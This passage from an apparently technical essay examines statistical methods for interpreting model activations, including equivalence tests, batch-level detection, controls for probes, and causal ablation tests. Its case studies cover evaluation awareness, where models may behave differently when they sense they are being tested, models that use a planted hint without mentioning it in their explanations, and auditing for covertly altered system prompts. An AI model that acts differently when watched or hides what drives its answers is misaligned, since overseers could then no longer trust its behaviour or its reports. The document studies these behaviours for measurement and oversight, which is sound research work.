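The experimenter chooses the smallest shift that would matter in each direction, which sets an upper and a lower bound. She runs two one-sided t-tests. One tests the null hypothesis that the true shift is at or above the upper bound, and the other that it is at or below the lower bound. If she rejects both at the 5% level, she concludes that the shift lies between the bounds. She will reject both exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely between the bounds.

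Suppose she decides that a d below 0.1 is negligible, because it allows an accuracy of at most 52%. The table shows four possible results, with the correlation at 0.9 as before.

| Pairs | Measured shift | t | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.2 | −0.15 to 0.19 | inconclusive |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.6 | −0.03 to 0.07 | negligible |
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.02 to 0.06 | real but negligible |
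| 200 | 0.20 | 6.3 | 0.15 to 0.25 | real and not negligible |

The first two results have the same measured shift and are both non-significant, but only the second supports a claim of no meaningful difference. The t-test and the equivalence test can both be significant without contradiction, as in the third result.

The bounds need a justification, and Tomek and colleagues suggest choosing them by comparison with a known effect. In their example, a drug halves the force of a muscle, and earlier work suggests that an acidification of about 0.3 pH units could do this. An experimenter might then set bounds of ±0.1 pH units. A change within those bounds would be evidence that acidification alone does not explain the loss of force. For activations, the bounds could be a fraction of the shift between two reference conditions.

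*Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* instead derives its equivalence bounds from the number of trials and the desired power. At 80% power, its formula gives bounds of about ±0.59 with 50 trials per condition and ±0.29 with 200. Because these bounds depend on what the experiment could detect rather than on how large a difference would matter, a fairly large difference can count as equivalent to none in a small experiment.

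An equivalence test on activations also covers only the direction tested. In the running example with isotropic noise, a direction estimated from 200 pairs has a cosine of only 0.10 with the true direction. A true shift of 0.2 would therefore measure 0.02 along the estimated direction, as in the table's second row, and the sentence would wrongly appear to have almost no effect. Before claiming equivalence, the experimenter should check that a reference condition produces a large shift along her estimated direction.

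Liu and colleagues correlated how effect sizes vary with depth in each pair of models, then used an equivalence test that counted correlations between −0.3 and 0.3 as negligible. Only two of the six pairs met this standard. Liu and colleagues describe the other four as inconclusive rather than significantly correlated, but the 95% intervals for all four exclude zero, which suggests weak or moderate relationships. Three of these four correlations are negative.

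Even the two positive results are less certain than their p-values suggest. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* reports that the actual error rate of this kind of test differs from the nominal rate when the sample and the bounds are small.

### Overlapping clusters with a d above 2.6

An effect size calculated from whole activations can be even more misleading than d_z. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) compared activations for pairs of responses in which annotators had chosen one and rejected the other, in nine settings (three model families and three datasets). They write that the two clusters mostly overlap but have distinct centroids, yet they report a d of 2.63 to 3.75 on the full activations and describe the separation as very substantial.

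These statements are hard to reconcile. If d measured separation along one direction, a value of 2.63 would mean an overlap of 19%, and 3.75 would mean 6%. A classifier could then correctly identify 91% to 97% of single responses and an even larger share of pairs. On new data, Galatolo and Beloucif's probes identified the preferred response in only about 58% to 80% of pairs.

Limited training data can make a probe much worse than the best possible classifier, but it can't be the whole explanation. In one dataset, HH-RLHF, annotators reportedly agree on about 63% of pairs. Suppose each annotator independently picks the more popular response with probability q. Two annotators then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.63 when q is about 0.75. If some pairs are harder than others, the average q is lower. So no measurement of the text could predict one annotator's choice much more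 than 75% of the time, but a d of 2.63 along one direction would imply about 97%.

The paper gives no formula for its d, but several calculations could produce such values. The simplest divides the distance between the centroids by the typical standard deviation of one entry, which adds up small differences across all the entries. If each of 2,000 entries had a d of 0.06, the total would be 0.06 × √2,000, or 2.7. Even with that total, combining the entries would classify a response hardly better than using one entry if their noise were almost perfectly correlated.

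The same calculation gives a large result even when there is no difference. For 2,000 entries, noise alone produces a value of about 2.8 with 500 responses per group and 4.0 with 250.

Another option is to measure d along a direction fitted to the same responses, but Hai and Li got a d of 3.24 this way in a simulation with no real difference.

Across the nine settings, d also stays between 2.63 and 3.75, although the squared MMD, which compares the full distributions, ranged from 0.0012 to 0.0789 and probe accuracy varied widely. So d probably reflects the number of entries and responses more than the strength of the preference signal. Galatolo and Beloucif shuffled the labels to check their plots of the clusters, and the centroids then coincided. Recalculating d with shuffled labels would show how much of it is noise.

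The difference seems to be real. The MMD test was significant in eight of the nine settings (p = 0.11 in the other), and the probes did better than chance on new pairs. The probes were 5 to 15 percentage points less accurate at judging a single response than at choosing between two. The running example has a similar gap, with 54% accuracy for single activations and 67% for pairs.

Galatolo and Beloucif also used such weak signals to label training data. They trained a probe on 500 labelled pairs, had it label up to 50,000 more, and trained models on the result. A judge model preferred these models to ones trained directly on the 500 original labels in four of five cases. With one training method on HH-RLHF, the probe's labels were as useful as somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 original ones. Many of the probe's errors presumably cancel out over thousands of pairs, but systematic errors would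 not. On the Nectar dataset, for example, the probe tended to fail on pairs whose responses differed in length.

### Decisions about a batch

Averaging can also make a decision reliable when each activation carries only a weak signal, if all the activations share one unknown condition. Suppose an observer receives activations for m different queries and knows that either all or none of the queries came with the added sentence. She averages the activations' projections and guesses "with the sentence" if the average is above the usual halfway point.

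For independent queries, the average has a standard deviation of 1/√m, while the shift is still d. The effective separation is therefore √m × d, and the accuracy is

Φ(√m × d / 2).

At d = 0.2, 95% accuracy takes about 271 queries. Classifying each query separately and taking a majority vote would take about 425, because a vote ignores how far each projection is from the threshold.

This calculation assumes that the queries have nothing in common except the condition. But a batch from one user might be mostly about cooking, and cooking might raise every projection a little. An observer who sees only one condition can't remove this effect by subtraction, as the paired test does.

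Let r be the share of the variance in projections that all queries in a batch have in common. The accuracy becomes

Φ(d / (2 × √(r + (1 − r)/m))).

As m grows, the second term under the square root approaches zero, but r remains. The accuracy therefore never exceeds Φ(d / (2√r)), which is about 67% when d is 0.2 and r is 5%.

| Queries in the batch | Accuracy if independent | Accuracy if 5% of variance is shared |
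|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 10 | 62% | 60% |
| 100 | 84% | 66% |
| 271 | 95% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 67% |

No number of queries can give 95% accuracy unless the shared variance is below about 0.4%. A correlation too small to notice between two queries can therefore make a large batch almost useless.

### Tissue samples as batches

Pathologists face this problem when they diagnose a tissue sample from images of many cell nuclei. *A Statistical Approach to Set Classification by Feature Selection* (Jung and Qiao, 2014) calls it set classification. In the paper's model, each tissue sample has its own average and spread, which vary around those typical of healthy or diseased tissue. Measuring more nuclei gives a more precise estimate of both. But if healthy and diseased samples sometimes have the same values, accuracy stays below 100% however many nuclei are measured.

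If all samples of one class had identical distributions, there would be no such ceiling. Jung and Qiao show that the best method would then add up the evidence from every nucleus. If the projections are normally distributed with equal spread, this amounts to averaging them, as the observer does with her batch.

They tested their method on five samples of normal liver and five of hepatoblastoma, a rare liver cancer, with 50 nuclei from each sample. They left out one sample at a time and trained on the other nine. With the full images, every version of the method misclassified only the ninth sample, which was also difficult for most competing methods. Its nuclei varied in a direction more typical of normal tissue, so imaging more of them would probably not have helped. With only ten samples, one error is compatible with a true error rate from nearly zero to about 45%.

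Jung and Qiao classified each sample by the average of its nuclei and the main directions in which they varied. In one simulation where the classes differed in both, the error rate was about 2%, compared with about 48% when adding up the evidence from single observations. An observer with a batch of activations could try the same, since an added sentence might change their spread. But she would need many labelled batches to learn how much batches normally differ, because one batch shows only its own average and spread, however many queries it contains.

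### Recognising a hidden system prompt

A system prompt is the instructions a company gives a model before a user's conversation begins. It is often secret, but it influences every response, so a batch of responses can reveal a change to it even if no single response does. Levin and colleagues introduced a test for such changes, called Prompt Detective, in 2025. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) used the test to look for attempts to give a model an ideological slant.

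1. The auditor asks the same questions several times under each of the two system prompts.
2. An embedding model turns every response into a vector that represents its meaning.
3. The auditor averages the vectors for each system prompt and measures the cosine of the angle between the two averages.
4. For each question, she shuffles the responses between the two groups, then recalculates the averages and the cosine.
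5. She repeats the shuffling many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the averages are at least as far apart as the original ones.

Shuffling within each question keeps differences between questions out of the comparison, much as matching does for activations. It also removes one source of the shared variation that limits how much batching helps, because both groups answer the same questions.

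Kröger and Barkett added religious beliefs or belief in a conspiracy theory to neutral system prompts for three models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the conspiracy experiment, the prompts told the model not to mention its beliefs, and the questions were about politics in general. They also altered a copy of the real system prompt of xAI's Grok 4 to favour a conservative Christian worldview. Across all experiments, the test detected 444 of 454 changes. It gave 5 false alarms in the 196 comparisons where the prompt was unchanged, which is consistent with the 5% significance threshold.

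These results are much better than the 67% ceiling might suggest, partly because the task is easier. The auditor has responses from both prompts and only has to decide whether they differ, not whether an unfamiliar prompt is neutral or biased. The added beliefs may also have changed the responses by far more than a d of 0.2.

With enough responses, the test can detect changes that have nothing to do with ideology. Kröger and Barkett report that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift, which they regard as a serious limitation for an audit. Every harmless rewording changes a prompt's average response. Collecting more responses gives a more precise measure of that average but doesn't show whether the rewording was harmless. An auditor could measure how far typical harmless edits move the average, then check whether the new shift is larger or points towards a particular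 ideology.

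## What a significant difference shows about the model

A t of 6.3 from a single significance test, using a held-out direction and 200 independent queries, leaves little doubt that the sentence announcing an evaluation shifts the average activation. It doesn't show that the model recognises an evaluation, which is what the experimenter wanted to know, because a sentence about the weather might also have produced a significant result.

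### Why "no difference at all" is almost always false

One objection to reading much into a significant difference is that it shows only that the experimenter changed the input, which she already knew. The argument is that a network computes different activations for different inputs, so a consistent change to the inputs almost always shifts the average activation, and a test with enough queries will detect any shift, however small.

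Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved the first premise for the usual kind of language model. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their last-token activations is a very smooth function of the model's parameters. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of parameter values with zero probability. They ruled out the first possibility by constructing parameters for which the two activations differ. A randomly initialised model therefore gives any two different prompts different activations with probability one, and training by gradient descent preserves this. They also made billions of comparisons between prompts in six models and found no two with the same activation. The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects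 Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out.

The second premise doesn't strictly follow from the first, because every query's activation could change and the changes could still average to zero. But that would be a coincidence, like two groups of men having exactly the same average height. The third premise holds because the standard error keeps shrinking as queries are added.

The result is still informative despite the objection. With 200 pairs, the test would usually miss a d below 0.05, so a significant result suggests that the shift isn't tiny. It doesn't show what caused the shift.

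### Comparing the sentence with other sentences

The test becomes informative when the two sets of prompts differ only in the property of interest. For example, the experimenter can compare prompts containing "This conversation is part of a safety evaluation" with prompts containing "This conversation is part of a cookery course", rather than with prompts that have no such sentence.

These sentences still contain different words, so with enough queries this test would almost always be significant too. She can avoid this by writing several announcements and several control sentences, and treating each sentence as one observation. Suppose she writes ten of each, the announcements shift the average projection by 0.2 more than the controls do, and the shifts within each group have a standard deviation of 0.2. With plenty of queries, the standard error of the difference is 0.2 × √(2/10), or 0.09,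 so t is 2.2 on 18 degrees of freedom, just above the threshold of 2.10. As with templates, more queries alone can't make a trivial difference significant.

### Length, words and format

A control sentence has to match the announcement in any feature that could cause a shift on its own. Length is the most obvious, since adding or deleting a sentence moves every later token to a new position. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, had to discard an early version of an experiment because deleting a sentence misaligned the token positions. The later version replaced the sentence with neutral text of the same number of tokens.

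*Rift* (2026) compared a small model's activations on prompts that asked it to answer honestly and prompts that asked it to lie. It scored each prompt by how many directions its tokens' activations spread across. This score rises with length, and the lying prompts were longer. For 20 facts about geography, the score averaged 0.160 for honest prompts and 0.238 for lying ones. Padding the honest prompts with repeated "Note:" tokens raised their average to 0.179, so length accounted for about a quarter of the gap. The lying prompt still scored higher for all 20 facts. *Rift* concludes that the remaining gap is about deception, but the lying prompts also asked the model to play a role, and padding doesn't control for that.

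Differences in format can mislead even more. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to tell benchmark questions from messages people had sent to a chatbot, using 1,076 prompts of each kind, similar in length. The probe labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions and none of the chat messages as evaluations. Devbunova then showed that the probe had learned to recognise the layout of a benchmark. When another model rewrote chat messages as benchmark-style problems, many of them multiple-choice, the probe labelled 94.5% of these as evaluations. Rewriting the messages in a formal academic tone had almost no effect.

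A second probe, trained on both contexts in both formats, labelled only 7.2% of the rewritten messages as evaluations. Devbunova takes this as a sign that the model does represent the context. However, the conversational "evaluation" prompts were opening lines from a benchmark of dialogues, and a single opening line contains little to show that it came from a test. The second probe may instead have learned to recognise the sources of the prompts.

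The wording of test data can have the same effect. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* examined a set of 400 prompts that several groups have used to score evaluation-awareness directions. A classifier based only on which words each prompt contained separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.993. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.595. A direction can therefore score well on this set without representing anything about evaluation.

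### Rounding differences between runs

Two runs of a model on the same text can differ slightly because computers round numbers. A graphics processor handles inputs in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding. This becomes a confound if the experimenter runs one condition in batches of 4 and the other in batches of 16, or runs the two conditions on different hardware.

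Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how batch size affects activations in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using three batch sizes and three number formats. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size changed the activation at the last prompt token by a median of about 1% of its length. In a more precise 16-bit format, the change was about an eighth as large. In 32-bit arithmetic, nearly all the prompt activations of the two larger models were bit-for-bit identical across batch sizes.

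Rounding errors spread over many directions, so a total change of 1% can be small in any one of them, even though it is larger than the shift in the running example, where the added sentence moves activations by at most about 0.3% of their length. If the errors spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, each direction gets an error of about 0.01 standard deviations, far less than the shift of 0.2. Consistent with this, only 0.076% of individual verdicts from the study's 768 probes changed when both runs used the same prompt.

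Small random errors hardly affect a test of averages, but a small consistent error could make the result significant. Khatri concluded that the noise has no systematic direction because the distances between runs with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 were all about equal. If the activations had drifted steadily with batch size, the distance from 4 to 16 would have been the sum of the other two. The equal distances rule out a large drift but not a small one. In the running example, random rounding errors would put two runs about 0.64 units apart, and a consistent drift of 0.1 along the tested direction would increase that distance by only about 1%. With 200 pairs, the same drift would still give a t of about 3.2.

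The experimenter can avoid the problem by mixing both conditions in every batch and using the same hardware throughout. She can also check for it by recording activations on unchanged prompts under two sets of hardware and batch settings, then running her paired test on those activations.

Recording activations while the model generates text requires more care, because the text can differ between runs and change the activations. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 changed the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, and by the 20th token a quarter of the runs had different tokens.

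### What each control excludes

Some controls replace the added sentence, others replace the direction, and one replaces the model. For each control, the table shows what a result rules out if it clearly exceeds the control's result.

| Control | Rules out as a full explanation | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo sentence of equal length | length, position, having any extra instruction | topic and choice of words |
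| The same words in shuffled order | the individual words | effects of ungrammatical text |
| Random direction | an effect that any direction would show | directions with unusually large variation |
| Random direction matched to the covariance | large natural variation along the direction | artefacts of how the direction was fitted |
| Direction fitted to scrambled labels | artefacts of the fitting | anything else that changes with the condition |
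| Randomly initialised network | information that untrained layers pass on from the words | whether the trained model uses the information |

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a placebo to study a reminder that warned models against seeing correlations that aren't there. The placebo was about as long but only asked for a clear, properly formatted answer. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that researchers can label, showed that both reminders affected features for structure and instructions, but only the warning substantially raised features for analysis and causal reasoning. Without the placebo, all these changes might have looked like effects of the warning's content.

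Results from shuffled text are harder to interpret. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026), which predicts brain activity from pictures and their captions, repeated a comparison after scrambling the captions' content words. Scrambling also substantially lowered the language model's accuracy, so the study doesn't use the result to measure what the intact meaning contributed. An experimenter who shuffles the words of her announcement has the same problem, because the odd word order may itself shift activations.

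A random direction is easy to beat. In 4,096 dimensions, it typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the true direction, so the running example would give a t of about 0.1 along it. A covariance-matched direction is a fairer comparison because it tends to lie closer to the directions in which activations vary most. To produce one, the experimenter draws a vector from a normal distribution with the activations' covariance and rescales it to length one. In the earlier example with 10 noisy directions of variance 100, this vector has on average about 20% of its squared length in those 10 directions, compared with 0.2% for an ordinary random direction.

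Scrambling the labels tests the whole fitting procedure. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* applied this control to published scores from four models, each under two prompt layouts. It recomputed the directions after randomly reversing the sign of each pair's difference, which removes any information about the condition. The average score from these meaningless directions was between 70% and 116% of the published score, and exceeded it in two of the eight cases. These averages are high partly because the published method takes the best score from any layer and ignores its sign, so even a meaningless direction scores above chance.

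### Dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of tests found regions of its brain that appeared to respond. Correcting for the number of tests removes the effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the internals of AI models has a similar problem, because many of the methods used find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights. The paper argues that statistical corrections like the one for the salmon can't fully solve this.

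The paper proposes testing a finding by running the same analysis on the trained model and on many copies with fresh random weights, then computing a p-value from the share of copies that do at least as well as the trained model. Twenty copies are enough for a p-value just below 0.05.

The test compared probes on trained BERT with probes on 100 random copies of it. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. A random network can do well because it passes on information about the words it receives, and words such as "awful" are strong clues to whether a review is positive.

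A third experiment used the small model Pythia-160m to predict the coordinates of places from their names. Its comparisons separate what the model computes from what its input already contains. The token vectors that enter the first layer accounted for about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones.

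The two conditions in the experiment with 200 queries use different text, so a random network would probably show a shift too. If the trained model's standardised shift were no larger than the random network's, there would be no evidence that it reflects anything learned. The trained model could still be using the information, whereas a random network would merely pass it on.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this test as a minimum. The deeper problem, it argues, is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same activations equally well, and more data of the same kind can't distinguish between them. It recommends treating an explanation as a simplified model of the network, fitted to answer a stated set of questions. Researchers should state those questions, the kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured errors. They should also report uncertainty,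 the alternatives their controls exclude, and any explanations that fit equally well. For the paired test, this would mean reporting that the announcement shifts the average more than matched sentences do, and listing evaluation awareness as one of several possible explanations.

### Whether the direction survives a change of wording

A direction that represented evaluation would stay much the same when the announcement changed from "This is a test" to "An auditor will grade your answer". *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* tested this with six ways of presenting a prompt as an evaluation and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use. Pairing each of the first six with each of the second gave 36 directions for each of ten models, all computed from the same task text.

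Two directions computed from the same wording on different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings had an average cosine of only 0.37. Of the total variance in the directions, 27% was common to all the wordings, 40% was specific to the evaluation wording and 32% to the ordinary wording. These shares imply a cosine of about 0.59 between two directions when only the evaluation wording differs, and about 0.27 when both wordings differ.

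In the running example, suppose the experimenter takes her direction from one announcement and tests it on another that produces an equally large shift. If the noise is isotropic and only the announcement differs, her expected t falls from 6.3 to about 3.7. If the comparison text differs too, her expected t falls to 1.7, and she would probably conclude that the second announcement had no effect.

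The first direction would become more general with more wordings, but not with more queries. The direction from one pair of wordings has a cosine of about 0.52 with the component common to all pairs, while an average over ten pairs with no wording in common would have a cosine of about 0.89. Even the common component may not represent evaluation, since it could come from any word or phrase that all the announcements tend to contain.

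### Detecting a shift and showing that the model uses it

Even a direction that passes every control might have no effect on what the model does, because an activation can contain information that no later layer uses. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared activations with behaviour in six models. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of sentences announcing either a real user or an AI evaluator. At the best layer, it separated benchmark prompts from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. They then had another model rate, from 0 to 3, how much awareness of being evaluated each reply showed.

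Across prompts, the correlation between the two measures was below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the measures are unrelated, because at least 93.9% of the replies scored zero, leaving little variation to predict.

A causal test changes the activation and measures what happens to the behaviour. When Heidari and colleagues added the direction to the activations of four models, the average score rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points. The direction can therefore influence what models write about being evaluated. But they varied the strength in steps of 0.2 times the average length of an activation. In the running example, one such step would be at least 64 times as large as the shift the announcement produces, so an effect at that strength doesn't show that the natural shift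 influences behaviour.

The experimenter can test the natural shift directly.

1. She runs the queries with the announcement but subtracts the average shift from the activation at the chosen layer and position. If the shift matters, the model should behave more as it does without the announcement.
2. She runs the queries without the announcement and adds the same shift, which should have the opposite effect.
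3. She repeats both steps with control vectors of the same length, because changing an activation in any direction may disturb the output.

Eftekharizadeh's experiments show how much the choice of control matters. Eftekharizadeh added a hint to multiple-choice questions, a sentence saying that an expert had picked a particular wrong answer. The hint made three models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but the models rarely mentioned the expert when asked to explain their choice. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanation still used the hint.

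In one model, a direction fitted to the hint accounted for about 95% of the variance in how activations changed when the hint named a different option. Removing the activation's component along this direction changed the model's predictions at the start of the explanation more than removing a covariance-matched random direction did. But a direction that the same procedure fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of it didn't depend on which option the hint named. The comparison with a random direction was therefore not enough to show that the model used the hint.

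When the experimenter removes a direction entirely, the edit is as large as the activation's component along that direction, so directions of equal length can produce unequal edits. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured every edit. A fourth model passed the main test in one experiment, but its edits along the real and control directions differed in size, so the result is hard to interpret. The models that failed could still have used the hint when explaining themselves, through another direction, layer or token, so Eftekharizadeh describes a failed test as "not established".

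### Why a small shift may or may not change behaviour

A shift too small for classifying single activations can still affect what the model does. Single projections are hard to classify because they also vary with topic and phrasing. But later layers receive the whole activation, not just its projection, as well as the activations of earlier tokens, so they may be able to separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the announcement.

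A tiny change in the activation can also determine which of two almost equally likely tokens the model generates. In Khatri's study, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs but only 0.14% of the probes' verdicts on the prompts. The change in batch size introduced random error in many directions, so the comparison shows how sensitive outputs can be but doesn't show what a shift along one particular direction would do.

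How much a small shift matters also depends on the query. Suppose the shift adds 0.1 to the log-odds that a model refuses a request. If the model had refused the request 50% of the time, that rate would rise to 52.5%, while a rate of 1% would rise only to 1.1%. Measuring either change would take thousands of queries.

The shift may equally well have no effect. Later layers may not respond to its direction, or they may get the same information elsewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example in which two components copy the same input, and the output is on if either copy is on. Removing one copy doesn't change the output, although either copy alone is enough to turn it on. Similarly, a language model can attend to the announcement directly, so removing the shift at one token may not change the model's behaviour even if the announcement does affect it.

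### An average that reveals what a model learned

The most striking findings from average differences have come from comparing two models on the same text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports on 33 models that had been finetuned, or trained further, on a narrow subject. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six played a game about hiding a word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

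They ran each finetuned model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the finetuning. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original model's activation from the finetuned model's for each of the first five tokens, then averaged over the samples. They examined what these averages contained. Testing whether the averages were zero would have been pointless, because the two models have different parameters.

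The researchers used two main methods to interpret the average difference. In the first, they inserted it into the model as the model processed a neutral prompt, then recorded which words the model predicted. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these words included "culinary". In the second, they used the difference as a steering vector, which made the finetuned model's replies resemble its finetuning data.

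To measure how informative the results were, the researchers gave them to an AI agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. A separate model graded the answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the true description. A grade of 2 usually meant that the agent had identified the broad subject. The baseline agents could only chat with the two models.

| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
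|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues also ran a causal test on models trained on false facts. They replaced the finetuned model's activation with the original model's, but only along the direction of the average difference. This made the model worse at predicting its finetuning data, whereas similar edits along differences between random pairs of activations had almost no effect. The edit improved predictions on unrelated text for two of the three models. They concluded that the finetuned models had overfitted to their narrow subject, which affected their predictions even on unrelated text.

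The method works less well when the training is more varied. Adding one unrelated sample for every ten finetuning samples substantially weakened the traces. With equal amounts of both, no agent's average grade exceeded 2, although the extra data also made some models learn the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. Language models assigned the grades, which adds some noise, though other graders gave similar results.
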